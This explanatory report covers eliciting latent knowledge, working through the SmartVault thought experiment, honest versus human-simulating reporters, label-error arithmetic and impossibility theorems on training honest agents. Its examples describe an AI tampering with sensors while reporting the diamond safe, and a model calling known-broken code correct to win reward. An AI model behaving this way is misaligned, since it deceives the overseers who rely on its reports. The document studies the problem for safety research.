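# Does supervised training alone lead a model to report what it knows?

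## What does it mean for a model to report what it knows?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, set out the problem in a December 2021 report. It focused on models that learn to predict the world. Such a model may know things that nobody can check from outside, such as that someone has tampered with a camera, and the people who rely on the model would want to be told. Developers usually get models to answer questions through supervised training, in which a model learns from examples that come with answers. It is unclear whether this training alone leads a model to report what it knows, or is just as likely to produce answers that people would believe even if they were false.

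### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* through an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop a thief. A person can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

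The core of that system is a *predictor*, which takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the SmartVault could take, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then looks for action sequences whose predicted footage would rate well, without anyone having to understand the actions themselves.

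This is useful, but some action sequences keep the diamond on the screen without keeping it in the room. The system might replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. In all of these cases the predictor predicts the footage correctly, but the footage is no longer evidence about the diamond.

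More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and because they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Instead, they attach a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter is a second output that shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An answer of "no" would be reason enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

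### Where the reporter's training answers come from

Supervised training uses examples that each pair an input with a desired output, called the *label*. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. For each example, the training procedure computes a *loss*, which is larger the further the model's output is from the label, and then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the labelled answer. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

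The training examples come from a range of situations called the *training distribution*. The loss depends only on the model's outputs on these examples, so two models that give the same outputs on all of them have the same loss, even if they work differently inside and would give very different answers on other inputs.

Labels can come from the data itself instead of from people. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model learns to continue a phrase such as "New Orleans is in". The text already contains the next word, and training raises the probability that the model gives to it. The SmartVault's predictor can learn in much the same way, since the camera eventually records the footage that the predictor tried to predict.

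No recording shows whether the diamond on the screen is real, so a person has to supply the answers used to train the reporter, and people can be trusted to get them right only when the situation is simple. Christiano and colleagues therefore first consider letting a weak AI operate the vault. Its actions are simple enough for people to follow everything that happens, and when it tampers with a sensor, it does so obviously. The trainers collect questions and answers about these easy cases, train the reporter on them, and hope that it will also answer correctly when a much stronger AI operates the vault. This hope has some basis, because the predictor has already had to work out what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

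### Two reporters that pass the same test

To see how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor simple enough to describe completely. It uses a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with a probability attached to each dependence. One variable represents the starting footage, one the actions and one the later footage. Many others represent what lies in between, from the voltage on a wire to the diamond's location. The predictor fixes the starting footage and the actions, computes the probability of every combination of the other variables, and reads off the later footage.

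The people who write the labels have a Bayes net too, with different variables. They see the starting footage, the actions and the later footage, and they infer the values of the other variables.

The *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. For example, the human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net records what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. It then answers the question from the human variables, as a person would.

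The *human simulator* ignores most of the predictor's computation. It applies human inference to only the starting footage, the actions and the predicted footage, and gives the answer a person would reach. The direct translator instead gives the answer a person should believe.

Christiano and colleagues make the contrast exact in an appendix, with a world that consists of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor assigns a probability *P*(*c*) to each possible history *c* of the whole grid. People never see single cells. They see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain the changing counts by a short list of familiar objects, one of which moves diagonally. Asked how likely it is that such an object is at a certain place at a certain time, the two reporters compute

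- direct translator: the sum of *P*(*c*) over all histories *c* in which the object's cell pattern is at that place and time;
- human simulator: the sum over all *c* of *P*(*c*) × *P*<sub>H</sub>(object at that place and time | counts in *c*),

where *P*<sub>H</sub> is the probability that a person would give after seeing the counts. All that the human simulator takes from a history is its counts. Whatever else the predictor has worked out about the cells is lost at that step.

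In both examples, the human simulator uses the predicted outcome. A reporter could also answer as a person would before seeing any outcome. The difference affects several arguments about ELK, so the two need separate names, and the ones used here are new. A *full-video human simulator*, the kind described in the 2021 report, answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage. An *input-only human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the starting footage and the planned actions alone.

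A numerical example in another of the report's appendices shows how much the three reporters can differ. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, which it has a 1% chance of doing. The plan under consideration repeatedly reads the same location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring memory and, through it, the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns a 49% chance to tampering. A person notices the repeated reads, considers them innocuous, and puts the chance of tampering at 1%.

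Suppose that the predicted footage shows the diamond in place, and treat tampering and a successful defence as independent. Under the predictor's probabilities, the chance of such footage was 1 − 0.99 × 0.51, or about 49.5%, so the probability of tampering given the footage is 0.49 / 0.495, or about 99%. Under the person's probabilities, the chance of such footage was only 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. Tampering and a successful defence were equally likely beforehand, so each now has a probability of about one half. A person who has not seen the footage still gives each a probability of 1%.

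| Reporter | What it works from | Chance of tampering | Chance that the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | The predictor's whole picture | 99% | 2% |
| Full-video human simulator | Starting footage, actions, predicted footage | 50% | 50% |
| Input-only human simulator | Starting footage, actions | 1% | 1% |

The input-only human simulator is nearly right about the diamond only because the person it imitates has not seen the misleading footage. It is the least accurate of the three about the camera.

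None of these differences would appear in easy cases. When people understand the actions and can see the results, they would believe what they should, so the direct translator and the full-video human simulator give the same answers. The input-only simulator also gives those answers if the actions are simple enough that people could have predicted the outcome.

### A game between a builder and a breaker

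The argument above follows a method that Christiano and colleagues use throughout and describe as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible case in which it might fail, such as one where the predictor and a person reason with different Bayes nets. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can reply that the case is implausible once the breaker fills in the details, or that training would find the good reporter. If neither reply works, the builder has to propose another strategy.

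The breaker's case does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a large neural network is not literally a tidy Bayes net, but they expect real predictors to do something similar among many other things, and they doubt that the added complexity would make honesty easier to train. They insist on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find a replacement.

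Results about ELK are judged by a demanding standard. A strategy that loses the game is not guaranteed to work, but it might still work on most of the models people actually train.

### When is it fair to say that a model knows something?

This report has so far used the word "knows" without defining it. Christiano and colleagues offer three informal criteria rather than a definition. All three must be met before the breaker can claim that a model gave a bad answer despite knowing better.

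1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any follow-up question about what the words mean.
2. The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete that people easily grasp, and the situation is a clear example of it and not a borderline one.
3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while it denies that the event took place.

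A SmartVault meets all three criteria if it predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* it is about to install a convincing fake, and its reporter then says that the diamond never left the room. The third criterion needs the most care, and how much it proves depends on the prediction. A photograph over the lens and an undisturbed room can produce nearly the same footage, so a predictor might get the footage right without representing the photograph. The evidence is much better when the footage includes a detail, such as a flicker at the moment of the switch, that the predictor could expect only by modeling the tampering.

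Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to speak of knowledge here at all. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's objection that a bare language model does not really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. The same objection could be raised against the SmartVault's predictor, which predicts footage instead of words.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected human beings for reproductive success and not for true beliefs, and people track the truth anyway, in some domains and some of the time, because doing so helped. Prediction could have the same side effect. Whether it does is a question about the inside of the model, and they propose four criteria that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

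- accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where the model ought to be right;
- coherence: it respects logic, so that a high value for a sentence goes with a low value for its negation;
- uniformity: it takes the same form across different subjects;
- use: the model's outputs depend on it in the way that one would expect of a belief.

All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that no language model meets them.

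Most of the evidence comes from *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property off a model's internal activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on one middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. So a model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to tell true from false. But accuracy on a test set is weak evidence by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took a probe that scored over 80% on common facts and tested it on sentences containing "not". Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. They also point out that any test set has to consist of settled facts, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. The SmartVault has the same problem, because the truth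 and what people believe are the same in the cases that people can check.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since tested language models against all four criteria. In large models, accuracy was strong, and pushing a model's internal activity along the direction the probe had found reliably changed its behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and the direction for truth was consistent across subjects when the probe was trained on diverse data. These results are much better than the earlier ones, but they do not settle the argument. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods based on a model's internals are too fragile for this purpose, and that the study of a model has to start from its behaviour.

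ELK doesn't need a theory of belief, but it does need the predictor's internal state to represent the fact in question in a form that its predictions depend on. Otherwise, a reporter would have nothing to translate. The Bayes-net example assumes this condition is met, but researchers would have to check it in a real network.

### Honest answers and true answers

A model can be honest and wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the distinction into definitions. Let *Y* be a *latent variable*, a fact that the person asking cannot observe directly. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* really is equal to *y*. It is honest if, given what the model has observed, no other value of *Y* is more probable according to the model's own picture of the world:

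Pr<sub>model</sub>(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr<sub>model</sub>(*Y* = *y*′ | observations) for every alternative *y*′.

Truthfulness depends on the world alone. Honesty depends on the model's beliefs, and so even a badly informed model can achieve it.

Friedl and colleagues use a football referee to illustrate how an honest answer can be false. The referee cannot see for himself whether a player is offside, so he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. On one occasion they are wrong, and he passes on their call. His answer is honest but false, and no one in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but he has convinced himself that they take bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside. He is also honest and wrong, but he had all the information he needed and erred because of his false belief about the linesmen.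 Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a model's honest answers are exactly the true ones once it is capable enough and its observations are sufficient to determine the answer.

Rewarding true answers can therefore encourage honest ones. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, his best policy is to say what he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be mistaken. ELK is difficult because nobody has an equivalent of the video review for latent variables. This can be so even when people have the same sensor data as the machine. Friedl and colleagues mention a drone that streams its laser measurements to its operator, who sees only an unreadable cloud of points.

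Under these definitions, the direct translator is the honest reporter, even though it repeats any mistake the predictor makes. A human simulator is dishonest whenever its answer differs from what the predictor's picture makes most probable. Dishonesty in this sense requires no intent to deceive, because the reporter has only learned to answer without using most of what the model knows. The definitions also assume that the model and people share one set of variables, so they don't cover ontology mismatch, where a human concept has no clear counterpart in the model.

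### Three senses of "training favours honesty"

People can mean quite different things when they say that supervised training favours honesty, and this causes much of the disagreement about ELK.

The strongest is a *strict advantage*, meaning that the honest reporter has a lower loss on the training data than every dishonest one. Suppose the training data includes the plan that corrupts the camera's memory, and the label correctly says that tampering took place. The loss is then about 0.01 for the direct translator, 0.69 for the full-video human simulator and 4.6 for the input-only one. With enough such cases, a training process that actually minimises the loss has to move away from both human simulators. But the advantage comes entirely from the labels. If they came from viewers who watched the footage and split evenly between "yes" and "no", the direct translator's average loss would be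 about 2.3 and the full-video human simulator's would still be 0.69, so training would favour the dishonest reporter.

A weaker claim is that *inductive bias breaks a tie*. The honest reporter and some dishonest one fit the training data equally well, but something else about the training process, called its inductive bias, leads it to the honest one. For example, neural networks might tend towards simpler solutions, and direct translation might be simpler than imitating a person's reasoning. Evidence for this kind of claim has to come from how training behaves and how complicated each reporter would be, since the two reporters have equal losses.

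Last, there may be an *open tie*, in which the reporters fit equally well and no one has identified anything that would select the honest one. Training then permits honesty, and "favours" can mean little more than that here. Christiano and colleagues judge that their own first strategy ends in an open tie, on the generous assumption that labellers never make a mistake. The theorem that gives Friedl and colleagues' paper its title also describes this situation. Astral Codex Ten compares the outcome to a coin flip, which may overstate what anyone knows, because the odds in an open tie are unknown.

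## Does training on answers that humans can check favour honesty?

Christiano and colleagues' baseline strategy is to train the reporter only on easy cases that people can label with confidence, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Even if every label is correct, honest and dishonest reporters can fit the labels equally well, so training could produce either. If some labels are wrong, a dishonest reporter can fit them better than an honest one.

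### Why perfect labels leave a tie

The direct translator and the full-video human simulator both answer every easy question correctly, so the loss does not favour either one.

If the reporters answer with probabilities, the direct translator can have a slightly lower loss than the human simulator. In an easy case, a person might be 99% sure that the diamond is in place while the predictor assigns this a probability of 99.99%. The direct translator's loss is then about 0.01 lower on each example. But a slightly different human simulator can remove this advantage by predicting which answer a person would think most likely and giving that answer with near certainty. The extra confidence doesn't raise its loss, because people are never wrong on this training data.

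Countless rules fit any set of examples, but the human simulator is harder to dismiss than an arbitrary one. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". They ignore such cases because they expect ordinary techniques for keeping models simple to rule them out. The human simulator is a single rule that applies to every question, with no arbitrary exception. It also describes how the labels were produced, since a person looked at the footage and the actions and wrote down what they believed.

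### Why harder predictions do not break the tie

A more demanding prediction task might seem to help. Predicting what happens when a powerful AI operates the SmartVault requires understanding things that people don't, so a reporter that only imitates people seems to be at a disadvantage.

In the baseline strategy it is no handicap at all, because the predictions do not pass through the reporter. Christiano and colleagues spell this out in an appendix, using a model that summarises a situation as a list of numbers, *z*. One part of the model guesses *z* from the starting footage and the actions. Another part infers *z* after also seeing what happened, and a third turns *z* into footage. The prediction loss is high when the footage is wrong or when the guess differs from the later inference. The reporter reads *z* and answers questions about it, and people's judgments of those answers supply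 a separate loss. Written as one sum, the training objective is

total loss = *L*<sub>prediction</sub>(*θ*) + *L*<sub>answers</sub>(*θ*, *φ*),

where *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers in the predictor and *φ* for those in the reporter. The prediction loss does not contain *φ*. If it is 2 on an easy task and 5 on a hard one, and both reporters have an answer loss of 0.01, then the total is 2.01 for both reporters on the easy task and 5.01 for both on the hard one.

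A harder task could still matter indirectly. It changes *θ*, and therefore what *z* contains, which might make direct translation easier or harder to learn. That would affect inductive bias, not loss. The loss would differ only if the answers fed into the predictions. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar propose such a design in *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, where the model has to rely on the reporter's output to make its predictions.

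### How label errors count against honesty

People who label 100,000 examples will get some of them wrong. These errors matter for ELK if a model can predict which examples they affect. Such *learnable label errors* follow a pattern, unlike random noise such as a slip of the mouse. For example, labellers might always miss a certain kind of fake diamond.

Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 labels are wrong and that every error follows a pattern that the human simulator reproduces. The human simulator then matches every label, while the direct translator contradicts 1,000 of them.

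One idealised way to compare the two is to ask how much information someone would need to reconstruct the labels from each reporter's answers. With the human simulator, they would need nothing more. With the direct translator, they would also need to know which 1,000 answers to reverse. The cost per label is

−0.01 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.01 − 0.99 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.99 ≈ 0.0664 + 0.0144 = 0.0808 bits,

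or about 8,080 bits for the whole dataset. This is also the total loss, with logarithms in base 2, of a reporter that gives the honest answer a probability of 99% every time.

The comparison should include the length of the reporters, because a simpler reporter takes fewer bits to describe. It favours the direct translator only if the direct translator is more than 8,080 bits shorter than the human simulator, which is about one kilobyte, or a thousand characters of plain text.

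| Patterned errors in 100,000 labels | Extra bits per label | Extra bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0015 | 147 |
| 100 | 0.0114 | 1,141 |
| 1,000 | 0.0808 | 8,080 |
| 10,000 | 0.4690 | 46,900 |

Collecting more data of the same quality makes training favour the direct translator less. The direct translator would need 80,800 extra bits to fit a million labels with 1% patterned errors, while its advantage in simplicity would stay the same.

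Random errors are much less harmful. If all 1,000 errors are random, neither reporter can predict them, so both need the extra 8,080 bits and training favours the simpler one. If half are random and half follow a pattern, the human simulator needs about 4,500 extra bits, and the direct translator's disadvantage falls to about 3,500 bits.

The figure of 8,080 bits is also a low estimate, because it applies only if the direct translator lowers its confidence to 99% on every question to allow for bad labels. If it instead reports the predictor's real confidence of 99.99%, its loss rises to about 13,300 bits. So label errors might make a reporter less candid about its confidence before they make it give any false answers.

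Gradient descent does not literally minimise this sum of bits, and it's hard to say how many bits either reporter would take up in a real network. The example is more useful for showing that a simpler reporter saves a fixed number of bits, while the number needed to account for patterned errors grows with every wrong label.

### Can trainers keep the errors low enough?

Christiano and colleagues think label errors are a less fundamental obstacle than the tie. If something about training favours the honest reporter when the labels are perfect, it will still do so with some small number of errors, which they call the margin of error. In the example above, if the honest reporter had an advantage of 5,000 bits, training would still favour it with up to about 560 patterned errors in 100,000 labels. They consider it premature to worry about data quality before anyone knows how large the margin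 is.

They also suggest several ways to stay within it. For example, the trainers could use a more forgiving loss, where they generate an alternative to each answer and penalise the original only if a person is confident that it is unambiguously worse. An honest answer would then not be penalised for failing to match a labeller's quirks. But few answers are unambiguously worse when they are probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, it isn't clear that giving this a 10% chance was a worse answer than giving it 90%.

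Another suggestion is to train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, so that the labeller can decline to answer. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be relatively easy for a model that can predict both the truth and human judgments. The suggestion assumes that the critic will reveal what it knows, which is close to the problem the critic is meant to solve. However, a person can check a specific objection more easily than they can think of it.

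Trainers could also use less data. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no errors, whereas a billion examples would require a rate of about one in a billion. Finally, trainers could look for the few examples that do most to push the reporter towards human simulation, and relabel or discard them.

Others see label errors as the central problem. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who was tentatively optimistic about handling these errors in the systems of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful ones. He argued that the best possible predictor of the labels a person gives will always involve a model of that person. On this view, there is less room for label errors as models improve, because a better model finds patterns in mistakes that once looked random.

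### Drawing the problem as a diagram

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned both parts of this argument into theorems. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which papers such as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already applied to the incentives of AI systems. Such a diagram is a Bayes net with two special kinds of node. A decision node represents something the agent chooses, and a utility node represents the reward. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent observes before it chooses, and all other arrows show what causes what.

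Their main example is a model that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. The diagram contains

- *Y*, whether the code really is correct;
- *D*, the model's answer;
- *E*, the verdict of a human engineer;
- *U*, the reward, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise.

During training, the code is simple enough for the engineer to see whether it works, so *E* always equals *Y*. Later, the model has to judge code with subtle failures, where the engineer can only infer from the code's appearance whether it works. Friedl and colleagues call a model that predicts the engineer's verdict an *evaluation simulator*. This is a more general name for the human simulator, since the answers need not be checked by a person.

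The theorems are about *agents*, where an agent is a complete rule for how to behave in every possible environment, including those that never come up in training. Two different agents can therefore behave identically throughout training.

### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 is the encouraging result mentioned earlier, that the honest answers of a capable and well-informed model are exactly the true ones.

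The proof relies on work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent which performs nearly as well as possible across a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of that environment. Let *δ* be an upper limit on the agent's *regret*, the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Friedl and colleagues show that, for small *δ*, the agent's probabilities for *Y* differ from the correct ones by at most *C* × *δ*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the environment.

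If the agent's observations determine the value of *Y*, then the correct probability of the true value is 1, and the agent must give it a probability of at least 1 − *Cδ*. When *Cδ* is below one half, the agent gives the true value more than half the probability, so its best guess is true. If *C* = 10, any regret *δ* below 0.05 is low enough. *C* tends to be larger when more variables influence *Y*, so complicated questions require a more capable agent.

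The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that the best policy changes when the environment changes and that the agent's answer affects only its reward. A reporter meets the last condition if people merely grade its answers, but it may not if its answers determine which plan the SmartVault carries out.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

Theorem 4.1 concerns what the model believes. It does not imply that training will produce a model that reports those beliefs. Friedl and colleagues approach whether training does so through Lemma 1, a more general result that applies to any kind of training.

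Let *U* be the goal that the developers intend and *V* some other goal. Suppose that exactly the same policies are best for *U* and for *V* in every training environment, but that in some other environment every policy that is best for *V* does very badly by *U*. An agent that pursues *V* everywhere with perfect skill will then get full marks for *U* throughout training. If a training strategy might produce any agent with full marks, it might produce this one, which will do very badly by *U* in the other environment. This kind of failure, which comes from having the wrong goal rather than from a lack of ability, is known as *goal misgeneralisation*.

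Theorem 5.2, the impossibility theorem of the paper's title, applies Lemma 1 to honesty. Let *U* reward the answer that is most likely to be true, and let *V* reward the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same answers are best under both. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some environment outside training, *U* and *V* favour different answers there. By Lemma 1, a strategy that does not distinguish between agents with full marks may produce the evaluation simulator.

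In the code example, even if the engineer labelled a million simple programs without error, the labels would be the same for "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call this code correct?", so more labels of the same kind would not help distinguish the two questions.

### When mistakes are predictable

Theorem 5.1 gives a stronger result for flawed labels. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues count a mistake as learnable only if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

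Suppose that some programs contain a bug which the model recognises but the engineer overlooks 80% of the time. For these programs, the answer "correct" matches the engineer's verdict 80% of the time, and "incorrect" matches it only 20% of the time. The model therefore earns more reward by answering "correct", even though it knows that the code is broken.

If the engineer overlooks the bug only 40% of the time, the honest answer matches the verdict in 60% of cases and is still the best one. The engineer's mistakes are partly predictable, but they do not count as learnable under the definition, because the engineer's most likely verdict is right.

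This leniency comes from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. The engineer's mistakes then do no harm until they outnumber correct verdicts in some group of cases that the model can recognise. With the logarithmic loss that is common in supervised training, any predictable mistake shifts the best answer at least a little. A reporter that predicts the engineer's verdicts will give "incorrect" a probability of 60%, for an average loss of 0.67, while one that honestly gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.85.

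### How strong are these results?

Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, not that it will. It would still hold if training produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000. The paper's abstract states more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, but the theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents.

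Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either of them. Under this definition, it is not very surprising that developers who cannot rule out the evaluation simulator cannot be certain of getting an honest agent. The theorem is useful because it shows that perfect feedback does not rule out the simulator. Someone who thinks that training tends to find the honest reporter can accept the theorem and argue that training is not indifferent, but they would need evidence about inductive bias, which the theorem does not address.

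Theorem 5.1 depends less on luck, but it applies only to agents that earn the maximum possible reward, and real training usually stops short of that. Suppose that programs with the overlooked bug make up 0.1% of the training data. A model that answers honestly about them loses 0.6 of a point on each, or 0.0006 on average across all the data. Training might never remove such a small loss, particularly if the dishonest alternative is complicated. The 8,080-bit example involves the same trade-off between reward and simplicity, and the theorem covers only the extreme case in which simplicity has no weight.

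A model can also give the engineer's wrong answer without being dishonest, if it shares the engineer's blind spot and believes the answer. To rule this out, the proof uses the result behind Theorem 4.1, that a sufficiently capable agent has accurate beliefs. But that result requires the agent to perform well in a wide range of environments and to have observations that determine the answer. A model that is optimal only on its training data might meet neither condition. Theorem 5.1 is therefore most convincing for models that clearly know more than their evaluators, which are the models ELK is about.

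The assumption of shared concepts matters more for Theorem 4.1 than for the negative results. If training can fail when the concepts match perfectly, it is unlikely to become reliable when they don't, so the negative results would probably hold without the assumption. Theorem 4.1 is harder to extend because a model could have an excellent picture of the world that contains nothing corresponding to the question, and then no answer would count as its honest one. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that honesty is hard to define without shared concepts.

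### Why proper scoring rules do not solve the problem

Statisticians have long known how to reward forecasters for stating what they believe. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their real probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.25 for a forecast of 90%, so the forecaster does best to be honest. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for a forecast of 70% and only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate.

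The logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, so most classifiers already train on one. But these rules need an outcome to score against. Forecasters can observe whether it rained, whereas trainers can't observe a latent variable and have only a label to use instead. If labellers who watch tampered footage split evenly between "yes" and "no", a reporter that answers 50% scores better than one that answers 99%. The scoring rule is working properly, because it rewards an honest forecast of what the labellers will write, which a human simulator provides.

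Friedl and colleagues emphasise a different limitation, which is that scoring rules, like auctions, are designed for someone who already has a goal and will receive a reward for each answer. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the winner gets the object. In ELK, developers want training to produce a model that answers honestly later, when nobody is scoring it. A scoring rule can make honesty the best policy on the training questions, but many different models will follow that policy there.

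Friedl and colleagues also point out that scoring rules usually apply to a full set of probabilities, whereas they study plain assertions such as "The sun is shining!". *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) defines a single feature of a forecast as *elicitable* if some score has its best expected value when the forecaster reports that feature correctly. The mean is elicitable, for example, but the variance is not. For Friedl and colleagues, an honest assertion reports the *mode*, or most likely value, and they cite a 2014 proof by Claudio Heinrich that no score elicits the mode.

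This obstacle does not apply to the setting of Friedl and colleagues, who define their networks over discrete variables. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) makes clear that Heinrich's result concerns continuous quantities whose probabilities form a density. For discrete variables with a single most likely value, a right-or-wrong score is enough to elicit that value, according to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017). Someone who thinks that sunshine has a probability of 60%, and rain and fog 20% each, expects to be wrong 40% of the time if they say "sunshine" and 80% of the time if they say "rain" or "fog". A right-or-wrong score against the truth would therefore elicit honest answers about the variables in these networks, but the trainers don't have access to the truth.

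### Work since June 2026

No rebuttal of the theorems appears to have been published by early October 2026, but work on the underlying problem has continued. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes training a language model on a range of evaluators instead of a single standard. The model's input includes information about how good the oversight is. Once the model is in use, developers ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve, hoping it has learned how answers change as oversight improves.

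Unlike the baseline strategy, this would penalise a model that always imitates the same evaluator, because the approved answers vary with the quality of the oversight. But the training data cannot include an ideal evaluator for questions that nobody can check. A model that responds to a request for ideal oversight with the truth could therefore have the same loss as one that responds with the verdict of the best evaluator it met in training. Theorem 5.2 would still apply unless training tends to continue the trend towards the truth. It might, since a steady improvement across many levels of oversight could make the truth the more natural extrapolation, but it would take experiments to find out.

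## Why might tasks beyond human understanding favour the honest reporter?

In the baseline strategy, harder prediction tasks don't favour the honest reporter because the predictions never depend on the reporter's answers. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar propose a *question-and-answer bottleneck*, a design in which the model must predict using only those answers. If some predictions require more than human understanding, a reporter that repeats what people would think should make those predictions less accurate.

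The bottleneck proposal was entered in a contest held in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The proposal won a prize in a category for reporters whose answers are useful to another AI. Most entries in that category had the other AI guess the predictor's internal activity. Winning proposals dealt with every counterexample the Center had listed so far, which is some way short of solving ELK.

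### Predicting through questions and answers

The design has two parts. The first takes in the starting footage and the planned actions, works out what is going on, and produces a function that answers any question about the situation. The second uses this function to produce the rest of the video. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar call these parts the reporter and the predictor. But *questioner* is a clearer name for the second part because, unlike the SmartVault's predictor, it does not work out what is going on from the footage.

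The questioner never sees the starting footage or the actions. It might ask whether the diamond will be on the pedestal, whether anyone will enter the room and whether the lights will stay on, and then produce footage that matches the answers.

This is an encoder-decoder model, in which one network compresses the input into a summary and another produces the output from it. Normally the summary is a list of numbers that only has to be usable by the second network, like *z* in the baseline strategy. Here it also has to support questions and answers in ordinary language. For example, a language model might have to answer questions about the footage well when given the summary as input.

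A bottleneck also requires the model to answer questions before it can predict anything, whereas in the formal problem statement of Christiano and colleagues, the model answers them after it has produced all of its other outputs.

### How the training works

Each round of training could go as follows.

1. The model receives the start of a recorded video and the actions that the SmartVault then took.
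2. The questioner asks a series of questions and the reporter answers them.
3. The questioner predicts the rest of the video from the answers, and the training procedure computes a loss by comparing the prediction with the recording.
4. Supervised training adjusts both parts to reduce this loss.
5. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward, adjusts the way the questioner chooses its questions. Its reward is higher when the prediction loss is lower.
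6. Separately, supervised training adjusts the reporter to match a dataset of answers written by people.

No dataset lists the right questions to ask, so the questioner needs reinforcement learning to try different questions and find out which answers help. The human answers also keep the exchange close to natural language. Without them, the two parts could give words their own meanings.

This proposal is therefore only roughly a case of supervised training alone, since it also includes some reinforcement learning and a special architecture. But the reinforcement learning uses the same prediction loss as the supervised training, so no part of the process rewards honesty itself. If the reporter becomes honest, it does so because honest answers improve its predictions or match the human answers.

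Krakovna, Varma and Kumar also suggest penalties to stop information from bypassing the bottleneck. Without such penalties, the questioner could ask what the input was and work everything out for itself. The trainers could penalise long or unpredictable answers. They could also train another network to recognise questions and answers that do not look human, and use it to penalise them.

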